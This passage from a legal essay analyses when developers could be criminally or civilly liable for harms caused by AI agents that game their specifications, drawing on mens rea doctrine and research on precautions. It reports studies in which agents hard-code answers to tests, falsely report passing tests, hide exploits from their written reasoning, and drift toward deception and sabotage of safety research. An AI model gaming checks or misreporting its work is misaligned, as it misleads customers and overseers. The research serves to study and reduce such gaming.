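Under the Code, recklessly damaging someone else's tangible property is criminal mischief. This covers a ruined machine but may not cover a deleted database on a machine that still works. The Code also makes it an offense to cause a catastrophe by fire, flood or any other means that could cause widespread injury or damage. Ginther and colleagues note that this is a more serious felony when committed purposely or knowingly than when committed recklessly. A developer whose agent brought down a region's power supply might face that charge, but very little specification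 gaming does anything comparable.

Much of the harm that specification gaming is likely to cause is hard to prosecute. An agent might delete a customer's data, report that its code passed tests it never ran, or fill in a missing entry with an invented one. The customer may lose a lot of money, but fraud offenses generally require intent to deceive. One branch of criminal mischief covers recklessly causing financial loss by deception, but a prosecutor would have to persuade the court to treat the agent's false report as the developer's deception. Hacking statutes cover some data loss, mainly where someone deliberately accessed a computer without permission. Often the customer's only practical remedy is to sue.

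When a statute names no state of mind, recklessness is enough under the Code's default rule, but negligence is not. Crimes of negligence are rare, and negligent homicide is the main example in the Code. A developer that failed to notice a risk to other people's computers is therefore unlikely to have committed a crime, however careless it was. Legislatures can also create offenses that require no fault, and the Code permits this for minor violations and for offenses defined in other statutes if the legislature plainly intended it. The side-effect defense would be useless against such a charge, because the prosecution would not have to prove what the developer wanted or foresaw.

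A developer might also learn of the danger only after release. Under the Code, failing to act is a crime only if the offense expressly covers it or some other law imposes a duty to act. A developer that keeps an agent running on its own servers after a warning is arguably still acting. One that published the model for anyone to download and did nothing after learning of a flaw has a better argument that it merely failed to act.

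Under the Code, a reckless killing is murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to the value of human life. The older American term for this was a "depraved heart". The man in *Malone* who played Russian roulette with his friend was guilty of murder on similar grounds, although he didn't want his friend to die. Ginther and colleagues observe that many such cases involve an unusually high probability of death, which brings them close to knowledge. A developer could come within this rule if it put an agent in charge of hospital ventilators after seeing it switch off alarms in test after test to improve its score, but nothing in the running example is nearly that serious.

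### Where other systems draw the line

English law has no separate grade of knowledge for results in murder, and a jury can find intention where the defendant knew the result was practically certain. The leading case is *Regina v. Woollin* (House of Lords, 1998), in which a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if the man had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury, and the jury convicted him of murder.

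The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn said that the phrase "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. If a defendant was not trying to kill or seriously injure anyone, the jury may find intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it. Even then, the jury does not have to find intention. According to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, an appeal court later held that *Woollin* had not made foresight of virtual certainty the legal definition of intention.

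An 86 percent chance of causing harm might once have been enough to prove intent. In *Hyam*, a woman set fire to the house of her rival in love, killing the rival's children, and the judge told the jury to convict her of murder if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. The House of Lords upheld her conviction in 1974 by three votes to two, but the three judges in the majority each used a different test. *Woollin* confirmed a much stricter test. Lord Steyn accepted that this test could let a terrorist escape a murder conviction if his bomb killed a member of the bomb disposal team, since that death would not have been virtually certain. He thought this tolerable because the terrorist would still be guilty of manslaughter, for which a judge can impose a life sentence.

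Recklessness in English law also requires awareness of the risk. In *R v G & R* (2003), two boys lit newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a bin and left, assuming that the fire would go out. It spread to the shop and caused more than £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions and overruled *Caldwell*, under which a person could be reckless without noticing an obvious risk. A defendant must now be aware of the risk, and taking it must be unreasonable in the circumstances known to him. The High Court of Australia later noted that Lord Bingham, one of the judges, had rejected the objection that this test would acquit people who should be convicted on public policy grounds.

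The English test is easier to meet than the Code's in one respect, because it requires only awareness of "a risk". The risk need not be substantial, and the conduct need not be a gross deviation. A developer that knowingly took a small risk for no good reason could be reckless in England but not in an American state that follows the Code. Australian federal law falls between the two, because its definition, as given in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*, requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk but does not mention a gross deviation.

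German law has no grade that corresponds to recklessness. Cases that would fall under it are treated as either the lowest form of intention, *dolus eventualis*, or conscious negligence. In both, the person recognizes that the harm is possible. A person who accepts that possibility and goes ahead has acted intentionally, whereas one who seriously trusts that the harm will not occur has only been negligent. The distinction matters because negligence is a crime in Germany only where a statute expressly makes it one, and the offense of damaging property has no negligent version.

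A person can accept a result without welcoming it. In a well-known case from 1955, two men planned to knock out an acquaintance and rob him. They first decided against choking him with a leather belt because it might kill him, and chose a sandbag. When the sandbag failed, they used the belt, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice held that they had killed him intentionally, although they would much rather he had lived, because they had accepted his death as a possible consequence of the robbery.

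A developer that had calculated an 86 percent chance of serious harm could hardly claim to have seriously trusted that nothing would happen. The claim would be much more believable if the chance were 2 percent and the developer had restricted and monitored the agent. German courts can also treat indifference as acceptance, which would count against the chairman in Knobe's story, who said he didn't care at all about the environment. American recklessness depends less on attitude, because sincerely trusting to luck doesn't make a developer any less aware of a risk it knew about.

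International criminal law sets a higher standard. Article 30 of the statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence, the person must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Lord Steyn described nearly identical wording in a draft English code as very similar to the virtual certainty test. Most lawyers read Article 30 as excluding recklessness and *dolus eventualis*. One of the court's pre-trial chambers accepted *dolus eventualis* in 2007, but another rejected it in 2009.

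This matters in the legal scholar Marta Bo's work on autonomous weapons and the war crime of attacking civilians. A commander who deploys a weapon that selects its own targets may know that it sometimes mistakes civilians for soldiers, but not be practically certain that it will do so this time. If Article 30 excludes recklessness, and the definition of the crime does not lower the requirement, the commander may not be guilty even if the risk was plainly unacceptable. The developer in the running example is in a similar position, although the court has no jurisdiction over ordinary software failures.

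### How well jurors tell the grades apart

The grade a developer receives may depend on whether a jury can tell knowledge from recklessness, and experiments suggest that juries would struggle to do so. Shen and colleagues wrote 30 short stories in which a man called John causes harm, ranging from trivial to fatal. Each story had five versions that differed only in John's state of mind: one for each of the Code's four grades and one in which he was blameless. The online experiments involved 1,326 American adults, and each person in the main ones read only one version of each story.

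In one experiment, 201 people read stories and chose which of the supplied definitions best fitted the main character's state of mind. They were right 78 percent of the time when he acted with purpose, 50 percent for knowledge, 40 percent for recklessness, 48 percent for negligence and 88 percent when he was blameless. Guessing would have scored about 20 percent. They labelled the reckless stories "knowing" 42 percent of the time, slightly more often than "reckless". Nine professors of criminal law classified 84 percent of all the stories correctly.

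Other participants rated how much punishment John deserved. They punished purpose most severely, then knowledge and recklessness, then negligence, and blameless conduct least, but they did not consistently punish knowledge more than recklessness. Without definitions, the ratings for those two differed significantly in only 6 of the 30 stories, and in one of those six the reckless John got the harsher rating. Giving participants the definitions did not help them separate the two.

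The wording was part of the trouble, because in some of the reckless stories John realised that harm was "very likely", which is close to practically certain. Ginther and colleagues ran new experiments with 1,613 people, using clearer definitions and lower probabilities. When they changed "very likely" to "some risk", correct answers for that version rose from 42 to 70 percent. Across all the revised versions, people recognised recklessness 59 percent of the time. But they still did not punish knowledge and recklessness differently, which suggests that many people can see the difference and do not think it matters morally.

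An earlier study by Paul Robinson and John Darley did find that people assigned more liability for knowledge than for recklessness. But their participants saw every version of a story side by side, which made the differences more obvious than they would be at a trial. The later experiments also have weaknesses. Participants were told John's state of mind, whereas real jurors have to infer it from evidence. Participants also didn't discuss the stories with each other before deciding, as jurors would.

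For many crimes, confusing knowledge with recklessness would not change the verdict, because recklessness is enough to convict. Ginther and colleagues identify homicide as the important exception in the Code, and note a parallel distinction in assault. The confusion would therefore matter most to a developer charged with murder, and might matter little to one whose agent had damaged computers.

Jurors may also find that a defendant who thought the risk was small acted intentionally. Ginther and colleagues describe an experiment by Mueller, Solan and Darley in which an employer sent a worker to do a dangerous repair and the worker was electrocuted. In one version, the employer thought there was a 3 percent chance of such an injury, yet 35 percent of participants said he had acted intentionally. A developer with a sound legal argument that it was at most reckless could still face jurors who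 think it meant the harm.

Whether jurors find that a defendant acted knowingly can depend on how the judge frames the question. In *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, Mott and Solomon (2026) asked mock jurors about a car thief who fled from the police, drove the wrong way down a highway and killed another driver. When the jurors could answer only "knowingly" or "not knowingly", 73 percent said that he had caused the death knowingly. When the instructions also defined recklessness and offered "recklessly" as an answer, the figure fell to 17 percent.

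The second group had to choose between the two terms, which exaggerates the effect. In another version, people answered separate questions about knowledge and recklessness and could say yes to both. There, the share who found knowledge fell from 58 to 34 percent. In a further experiment, the share fell even when the instructions only mentioned recklessness and jurors could not choose it. A developer on trial for an offense that requires knowledge would have good reason to ask the judge to define recklessness as well, even if a finding of recklessness would mean an acquittal.

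## Whether knowing that some run will do harm counts as knowledge

A developer that expects 20 serious harms in a million sessions is practically certain that its agent will hurt somebody, yet each session carries a risk of only 20 in a million. Whether that certainty counts as knowledge depends on whether the law treats all the sessions as one piece of conduct or each session as a separate one, and the Model Penal Code doesn't specify which.

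This developer has statistical knowledge, meaning they are aware that an activity as a whole will very probably harm someone, but don't know which act will cause the harm or who the victim will be. Someone with individualized knowledge is aware that a particular act will very probably harm a particular victim. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons analyzes the difference in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). Courts generally treat individualized knowledge as far more blameworthy, and Simons thinks they are largely right, though explaining why is harder than it seems.

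### Two tunnels, a car and a trapped worker

Simons uses several invented cases. Agatha builds a tunnel with all reasonable care and still expects about a dozen workers to be seriously injured. Bertha builds one with fewer precautions, so she should expect about 30 percent more injuries, or between 15 and 16. Clara sees a man in the road and drives over him. Eleanor, who is also building something, lowers a heavy fitting into place knowing it will crush a worker trapped underneath.

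Agatha has committed no crime and isn't negligent, because she took reasonable care. Bertha is negligent, and she may be reckless if she realised she was taking an unjustifiable risk. Clara and Eleanor harm their victims knowingly, even if neither wants anyone hurt. If the victims die, both women could be guilty of murder, and in a civil case a court would treat the harm as intentional.

These verdicts seem right, but certainty of harm can't explain them. If the injuries are independent, Agatha has about a 6 in a million chance of finishing the tunnel without one, so she is at least as sure as Clara that somebody will be hurt. She also expects 12 victims, while Clara expects one.

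Even after subtracting the unavoidable injuries, Bertha is close to certain that her own carelessness will injure someone. Her missing precautions account for between three and four of the injuries she expects, and the chance that they cause at least one is about 97 percent. The law still wouldn't ordinarily class her with Clara.

The difference also doesn't depend on knowing who the victim is. Clara may not know the man's name. If he were hidden under a blanket and she knew only that someone was there, driving over him would be no better.

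### The limit in the Restatement

Tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, has faced the same problem. The American Law Institute's Restatements summarise the rules that American courts apply, and courts often follow them. Under Section 1 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010), a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or knowing that it is substantially certain to result. On its own, the second test would make Agatha an intentional wrongdoer.

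Comment e to section 1 recommends applying the substantial-certainty test only where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims within a localized area. A railroad company can be sure that its trains will injure people over the years, and a knife manufacturer can be sure that some customers will cut themselves, but neither injures anyone intentionally. The comment adds that the test becomes less persuasive as the victims become harder to identify, the period grows longer and the chain of causes becomes more complicated.

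The release of a coding agent has all three of those features. The outsiders it might harm are scattered across the internet, the sessions may run for months, and a customer's task and the agent's own behaviour come between the release and the damage. Under comment e, a forecast of 20 serious harms would not make them intentional. The comment concerns civil liability and doesn't bind a criminal court, but the Code defines knowledge so similarly that a defense lawyer would surely cite it.

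The "small class" in comment e matters most in workplaces. In North Carolina, an injured employee can sue an employer who intentionally engages in misconduct while knowing that it is substantially certain to cause serious injury or death. *Woodson* set this standard and used a bomb-thrower as an example, but the court in *Powell v. S & G Prestress Co.* later observed that the example sets a higher standard than the one *Woodson* applied. An employer that took the guard off a cutting machine might therefore be liable without knowing which worker would lose a hand. Agatha would not be liable, however many injuries she expected, because the rule also requires misconduct.

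### Why scale alone adds no blame

Comment e doesn't fully explain why it draws the line where it does. Simons's explanation starts with two principles of invariance, which hold that a person's blame stays the same when certain facts change. Under the first, repeating an act does not by itself make the person more culpable, even though each repetition makes harm more likely. Under the second, exposing more people to the same risk does not by itself make the person more culpable either.

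Driving shows why the first principle is attractive. Suppose each mile of careful driving carries a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. A driver who covers 20,000 miles a year has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a death that year. A delivery company with 50,000 such drivers can expect ten deaths a year and is practically certain of at least one. If that certainty counted as knowledge, the company would be knowingly killing people every year, while 50,000 self-employed drivers delivering the same parcels with the same care would not be.

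The same thing happens with AI agents. Suppose that ten companies each run 100,000 sessions of the agent in the original example, which has a 2 in a million risk of serious harm per session. Each company has an 18 percent chance of causing at least one serious harm. If the ten merge, the merged company's chance is 86 percent. If it then ran ten times as many sessions, at least one serious harm would be practically certain, although neither the agent nor the care taken with it had changed.

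The balance of benefit and harm, by contrast, does not depend on scale. If each session is worth b, the probability of harm is q and the harm costs h, the net benefit of n sessions is

n(b − qh).

With the earlier figures of $50 for the benefit and $10 for the expected harm, the benefit is five times the expected harm whether there is one session or ten million. If b is less than qh, even the first session was expected to do society more harm than good. In both cases, the chance of at least one harm, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, approaches certainty as the number of sessions grows, so it can't be used to tell whether a developer should have released its agent.

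This reasoning works only if the benefit grows along with the risk. Someone who fires a rifle into the air in a city is more culpable than someone who does it in a desert, because the shot endangers more people without bringing more benefit. An agent that reaches thousands of outside computers when its task needs only one also adds risk without adding benefit. Later sessions may also be worth less than early ones if customers use them for trivial tasks. A developer's evidence can change between sessions too, so a session it could justify in January may not be justifiable after an accident in March.

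A careless developer with a million sessions may still have done more wrong than one with a single session, because it has taken an unjustified risk a million times. A court could reasonably impose a heavier penalty. But many reckless acts don't add up to a knowing one, just as a hundred thefts don't add up to a robbery.

### Risk concentrated on one victim

The invariance principles explain Agatha's case but not Clara's or Eleanor's. For those two, Simons relies on the further principle that knowingly concentrating a grave risk on one victim is especially hard to justify. Exposing a million people each to a one-in-a-million risk of death has the same expected number of deaths as exposing one person to certain death, but the reasons that could justify the first usually can't justify the second.

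One reason is that people can sensibly accept small risks in exchange for the benefits of a risky activity. Almost everyone benefits from roads and accepts a small chance of dying on one. Clara could not sensibly accept being run over in exchange for those benefits. Eleanor's worker may have accepted the ordinary dangers of construction when he took the job, but that did not mean agreeing to be crushed to keep the work on schedule.

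Another is that someone who knows where the harm will fall can usually prevent it by doing one specific thing. Clara can brake, and Eleanor can wait until someone frees the worker. Agatha could prevent all of the dozen injuries only by not building the tunnel.

A developer is most likely to face the equivalent of Eleanor's choice after release. Suppose a monitoring system alerts the staff that an agent is deleting patient records at a particular clinic. They can stop the session, but they let it continue because restarting the task would lose a day's work. They know which session is doing the damage and whom it is hurting, so they have individualized knowledge of any further deletions, even if the agent's overall rate of serious harm is one in a billion.

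A developer can also concentrate the risk by how it assigns work. In one version of the running example, all the risk comes from 10,000 dangerous sessions, each with a 2 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. No outsider faces much risk if those sessions reach computers all over the world, but if they all connect to one business partner's network, that partner faces the entire 86 percent chance of serious harm. This is still short of practical certainty, but the developer can no longer treat the forecast as a statistic about the public at large, because it knows whom to warn.

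*Commonwealth v. Malone*, the revolver case that Johnson analysed, shows why repetition needs this qualification. The man pulled the trigger three times at the same friend, exposing him to a 60 percent risk. If he had aimed at three different people, with a fresh random chamber for each, each person would have faced a 20 percent risk. The pulls would be outrageous in either case, but only repetition against the same person brings the shooter closer to individualized knowledge.

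### Defiance and extreme cases

Simons allows exceptions to the invariance principles for people who were already at fault. One is for the faulty actor who persists in defiance of norms. Repeating a wrong can increase such a person's culpability because it shows contempt for the rule they are breaking, not because the probabilities add up.

A developer might fit this description if it released an agent with unrestricted network access, learned that the agent had damaged outsiders' computers, promised to restrict the next version and then released that version with the same access. Although the developer still wouldn't know who would be hurt next, a court could fairly judge the second release more severely than the first, especially if a regulator had ordered the restriction. A developer that kept releasing a reasonably safe agent, knowing that some accidents were unavoidable, would not fit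 the description, however many releases it made, because repeating justified conduct doesn't defy any norm.

Extremely unjustifiable conduct is the other exception. Suppose a shopkeeper learns that one bottle in a batch of a thousand contains a deadly poison and sells them all anyway to avoid losing $10,000. Each customer faces only a 1 in 1,000 risk, and the shopkeeper doesn't know which one will die. Most people would still see little difference between the shopkeeper and someone who knowingly hands over the poisoned bottle.

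The seller's conduct is so bad because of the risk taken in each sale, since no decent person would take a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a customer for $10. For the same reason, the exception would rarely apply to a developer. An agent that is worth five times its expected harm falls far outside it. An agent that kept disabling the alarms on hospital ventilators might fall within it, but any deaths it caused could already count as murder under the Code's rule on extreme indifference to human life.

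These exceptions make Simons's account less precise. A prosecutor can argue that almost any bad release was extremely unjustifiable, and the idea itself sets no threshold. But the account would be worse without the exceptions, because it would have to treat the shopkeeper as merely taking a thousand small risks.

### Statistical victims as real people

Lisa Heinzerling, a scholar of environmental law, has long objected to treating unidentified victims as less than full victims. Heinzerling (2000) points out in *The Rights of Statistical People* that the "statistical person" of economic analysis is no one's sister, daughter or mother, and in one conception is only a collection of risks. Most people say they could not put a price on the life of a relative or friend. Economists avoid that difficulty by pricing statistical lives instead, although each person who dies will be somebody's relative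 or friend.

Heinzerling (2006) makes the point in moral terms in *Knowing Killing and Environmental Law*. She argues that the prohibition on knowingly killing people is one of the most deeply embedded moral values, and that it is incompatible with cost-benefit analysis, which permits deaths whenever the benefits are large enough. In *Environmens Rea*, Moffa extends the argument to criminal law and considers whether officials could be culpable for environmental decisions. Moffa considers it irrelevant that nobody knows who the dead are.

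Both are right that a victim's anonymity is no excuse. If an agent wipes a stranger's records, the stranger loses as much as if the developer had picked the victim from a list. But Simons's argument depends on how much risk any one person bears and what could justify imposing it, not on anonymity. Under it, the driver who runs over an unknown man under a blanket would be to blame.

Taken literally, a ban on all statistically certain killing would also prohibit too much. It would condemn the delivery company, Agatha if she expected a death among her workers, and anyone who runs a large hospital, where some patients will die from routine operations that were worth the risk. A defender of the ban would have to limit it to unjustified killing. Whether the ban covers an act would then depend mostly on whether the act is justified, and Heinzerling's complaint would become one about how regulators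 justify risks.

That narrower complaint is serious for AI developers. Agatha's workers are paid for their labour, and drivers endanger one another on roads they all use. Waisman's *At Risk with No Benefit* concentrates on environmental risks to people who gain nothing from the activity, such as someone who breathes pollution from a nearby factory but may not benefit from the factory in any meaningful way. The outsiders in the running example are in much the same position, since they don't use the agent and may never have heard of it.

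This weakens the argument that everyone can accept small risks for the sake of shared benefits. A developer could answer that outsiders benefit indirectly from cheaper and better software, but a business whose servers have been wrecked will find that a weak answer. The lack of benefit makes the risk harder to justify, but it doesn't make the developer any surer about who will be harmed. It therefore supports a finding of recklessness, or a duty to compensate, better than it supports a finding of knowledge.

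### The consequentialist case against the distinction

The economists and legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell object on nearly opposite grounds. *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002) argues that legal rules should be judged only by their effects on people's well-being, and that ideas of fairness should carry no independent weight. If so, a certain injury to one person is no worse than a thousand people each facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same injury, unless the certain injury has worse effects, such as greater fear.

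Kaplow and Shavell can still explain why most people recoil from Clara. They regard moral intuitions as social norms that people absorb because the norms are useful in daily life. Someone who knowingly injures a person in plain view could nearly always have avoided it easily, so a strong aversion to doing so generally produces good results. They would say that the aversion is a poor guide for a legislature or court deciding how safe a tunnel should be.

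In most real cases, this gives the same verdicts as Simons's principles. Braking delays Clara by a few seconds, and stopping the session at the clinic sets the developer back a day. The two approaches differ when sparing a known victim is very expensive. If waiting for rescuers would cost Eleanor $50 million, and society would ordinarily spend no more than $12 million on a safety measure expected to save one life, a strict comparison of costs favours crushing the worker.

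Kaplow and Shavell could reply that workers would be terrified if employers were allowed to make this calculation, and that their fear should count against allowing it. Perhaps it should, but that doesn't seem to be why Eleanor must wait. Her act would still be wrong if nobody found out. Readers who share that judgement can take the case as good evidence that concentration matters in itself, while others will see the distinction as a useful rule of thumb.

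Neither view implies that a developer knowingly does wrong just because there are many sessions. For a consequentialist, the developer's certainty that somebody will be hurt matters only as part of the expected harm, and comparing that harm with the benefit gives the same answer however many sessions there are.

### A single test of unjustified risk

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, in *Crime and Culpability* (2009, with contributions by Stephen Morse), propose merging purpose, knowledge and recklessness into one requirement, which would make the dispute unnecessary. A person would be culpable if the risks they believe they are imposing on others are too great to be justified by their reasons for acting. Simons explains in a review of the book, *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, that the proposal would also replace the list of separate offenses with a single crime of showing insufficient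 concern for other people's legally protected interests.

Under this test, a jury would compare the developer's own estimate of the harm with its reasons for releasing the agent, so nobody would have to decide whether a million sessions are one act or many. Those reasons would include any justification the developer knew of, even if it wasn't the motive, so a company that cared only about revenue could still rely on the benefit to its customers. The prosecution would no longer need to find an offense that covered deleted data or false reports of passed tests.

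The test would be harsher than current law in some ways. Results would not matter, so a developer that took an unjustified risk would deserve the same punishment whether its agent harmed two companies or, by luck, none. The risk would not have to be substantial either. Simons points out that under it, a man who walked through a crowd solely because he hoped someone would bump into him and get hurt would be a criminal.

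In other ways, it would be very lenient. Alexander and Ferzan require conscious awareness of the risk, so negligence alone would not be criminal. A driver who speeds round a blind bend, confident that he can stop in time, would go unpunished. So would a developer that had never tested its agent but sincerely, even if foolishly, thought it harmless. Simons thinks this requirement is too demanding and also denies that recklessness can be the only criterion of culpability.

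Simons also doubts that juries could apply the test. Under the book's model instruction, jurors must weigh the defendant's reasons against the risk, but they get no guidance on which reasons count. Juries rarely have to do this under existing law, because justification is seldom in dispute in a routine prosecution for, say, theft. It would usually be the main issue in a trial over an AI release, so the merged test would change the jury's task less than usual there.

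Eleanor's case is harder for the proposal to handle. If the only test is whether reasons outweigh risks, a sufficiently expensive delay might seem to justify killing the worker. Alexander and Ferzan recognise this difficulty and ask how to assess someone who violates a moral constraint when the consequences would justify the risk. They could give a known victim's life special weight, but then the weighing would again depend on the difference between individualized and statistical knowledge.

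### What a known rate can prove

Under the merged test, it matters a great deal whether a prosecutor tries to prove knowledge or recklessness, because recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk and the Code's definition of knowledge does not. If a court combined all the sessions to find knowledge, a careful developer would meet the definition as fully as a careless one and would need a separate defense. Combining them to decide whether a risk was substantial enough for recklessness is much less dangerous, because the prosecution would still have to prove that the risk was unjustifiable.

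Judging the project as a whole may even be necessary. Each hour of work in Bertha's tunnel may carry only a small risk, so if a court examined each hour separately, she might escape a charge of recklessness just by spreading her carelessness over a long project. Judging the whole project makes her liable without making Agatha liable too. This is consistent with the invariance principles, because scale shows only that the risk was large enough to matter in criminal law, and whatever made the risk wrong to take was already present in the first hour.

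A developer's forecast is therefore much better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge, since it shows that the company was aware of the danger. Suppose the company could have removed nine-tenths of the risk by restricting network access, with almost no burden on its customers, and chose not to. It has then done roughly what Bertha did, but to a greater degree, since she increased the unavoidable harm by 30 percent and the developer multiplied it by ten.

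A rate could occasionally amount to knowledge by itself. METR saw an early version of o3 game every run of one research task. If an agent gamed a customer's task just as reliably, and the exploit wiped the customer's database each time, a developer that had seen those results and started another run for that customer would be practically certain that this run would wipe the customer's database too.

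## When a known risk is unjustified

Few developers can still deny that they foresaw a risk of gaming, and the claim that they did not intend the harm is seldom decisive. The side-effect defense therefore depends mostly on whether the risk was worth taking. The answer depends on both the size of the risk and how easily the developer could have avoided it.

### Weighing a risk against a precaution

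The best-known American formula for reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the loss if it happens. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so in practice P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

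The benefit of the activity does not appear in the formula, but it matters in two ways. First, if a precaution makes an agent less useful, the lost usefulness is part of B. Second, after taking every precaution worth taking, a careful developer releases the agent only if the benefit of the release outweighs the remaining risk.

The formula gives a dollar of damage the same weight whether it falls on a customer or on an outsider who never accepted the risk. In close cases where outsiders bear the harm, Walzer's duty to reduce it would favor taking the precaution.

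Legal scholars writing about AI have mostly opposed negligence and preferred other rules, such as strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a qualified defense of negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models that today's agents run on. One reason is that negligence takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer.

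In the earlier figures, a session is worth $50 and carries $10 of expected harm. If the developer keeps only $8 of the $50, under strict liability it would lose $2 on every session and stop offering them, although each one does $40 more good than harm. Under negligence it would pay only if it had been careless. This argument for negligence is weaker where a cheap precaution exists. A developer that could cut the expected harm to about $1 could pay for all of it and still make a profit.

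### Closing loopholes

Thaman provides the best evidence that a simple precaution can work, comparing the benchmark's ordinary environment with a hardened one. The ordinary environment followed common practice, with scoring scripts in the agent's workspace and revealing files next to the ones the agent needed. The hardened environment checked each step of the work, rejected malformed output, protected the scoring files, randomised intermediate results and hid files the agent had no reason to read.

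Hardening cut the average exploit rate by 87.7 percent, from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Agents completed 83.2 percent of tasks before hardening and 82.8 percent after, a difference that chance could easily explain. No single measure produced the full reduction. Stricter scoring boundaries alone cut exploits by 41.5 percent, and hiding files alone cut them by 36.9 percent. Once o3 could no longer reach the folder of precomputed identifiers, it solved the log-searching task without the exploit.

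Thaman describes these measures as technically straightforward but rare in public benchmarks. However, Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits. Because the agents had no network access, the experiment also could not show whether hardening would keep an agent out of other people's computers.

### Telling the agent not to cheat

The easiest precaution is to instruct the model not to game the task, but early results were discouraging. Rogero reprints an experiment from METR's 2025 report in which a model gamed a task 80 percent of the time with the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 percent. "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70 percent, as did a longer appeal that said the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. When the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended,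 the rate was 95 percent.

More specific instructions worked better in later experiments. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the exploit that each setting allowed, such as hard-coding the answers to tests. Exploit rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. They fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding settings. The researchers expect a smaller effect in real use, because a developer won't know every exploit to forbid.

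The study also tested giving models a way out of impossible tasks. When agents were told to skip any data-entry task they could not do, exploit rates in that setting dropped below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. Across the three settings with impossible tasks, the option greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but other models gamed as often as before or slightly more.

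Roth and colleagues found that all five models they tested hacked games less when prompted to follow the rules, and even less when explicitly forbidden to hack, though some hacking continued under the ban.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated, while the other five cheated in 65 to 100 percent of attempts, mostly by writing code to fit the faulty test.

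Ozer and Nti then added a sentence telling the agent that the specification took priority, and to leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict. They also told the agent that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. Before this, the five models had cheated 88 percent of the time under matching conditions. With the guidance, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts, and the agent reported the problem in 279 of them.

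The five models that had cheated before made 200 of the attempts. By the 3/n rule, zero cases in 200 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent, and those attempts reused the same 20 tasks. Still, the contrast with METR's experiment is large. A likely reason is that "do not cheat" leaves the agent to work out what counts as cheating, whereas the new guidance told it how to resolve a particular conflict and gave it an honest way to finish. *EvilGenie* (2025) supports this explanation, since it found far more gaming on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones.

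Telling agents that a human auditor would review their changes was less reliable. It reduced cheating from 97 to 75 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95 to 43 percent for Kimi K3, but it made no clear difference for the other three models that cheated. Across the five models in the original plan, the effect was too uncertain to pass the statistical test Ozer and Nti had preregistered.

A developer can therefore do a lot about the conflicts it can anticipate, with almost no effort. But as Ozer and Nti point out, operators cannot anticipate every conflict, so it also matters what a model does when nobody has told it which instruction takes priority.

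### Changing the training

That default behaviour depends partly on whether training rewarded gaming. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares two models after ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks and after training that deliberately rewarded exploits. On one set of impossible coding problems, the first model gamed 0.5 percent of the time after ordinary training and 52 percent after the training that rewarded exploits. The second model's rates were 6.4 and 13 percent. Ordinary training still raised one model's gaming rate on a different test from 23 to 30 percent, but the results suggest that a developer can avoid much of the problem by finding and fixing exploitable training tasks.

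Penalising a model whenever its written reasoning mentions an exploit can backfire. Rogero notes that a model trained this way may learn to leave exploits out of its reasoning while still using them. A developer that omits this precaution may therefore be acting reasonably, even though it looks like another easy fix.

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach. During training, the developer tells the model that gaming is acceptable in this setting, mainly to keep the gaming from leading to wider misbehaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to game coding tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When the training prompt presented gaming as acceptable, the models still gamed the tasks, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

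Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this in a separate model. By the end of training the model gamed nearly every task, but with the inoculation prompt it scored about the same on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to game. Giving the model the same message beforehand, through about 56,000 synthetic documents, made the wider misbehaviour worse. Jose and Stastny also cite another group's replication, which found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested.

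The method can also leave problems that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but sometimes misbehaved when a prompt resembled the ones used in training, even if the new prompt was innocent or had the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

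Inoculation sometimes reduces gaming itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole almost every time when the training prompt pointed it out, and hardly ever once the researchers removed that part. A developer has good reason to try inoculation, but relying on it alone would be hard to defend.

### The running example with a precaution

The original developer expects two serious harms in a million sessions and has an 86 percent chance of causing at least one. If hardening cut harm by the same 87.7 percent as it cut exploits in Thaman's benchmark, the expected number would fall to

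2 × (1 − 0.877) ≈ 0.25,

and the chance of at least one serious harm would fall to about 22 percent.

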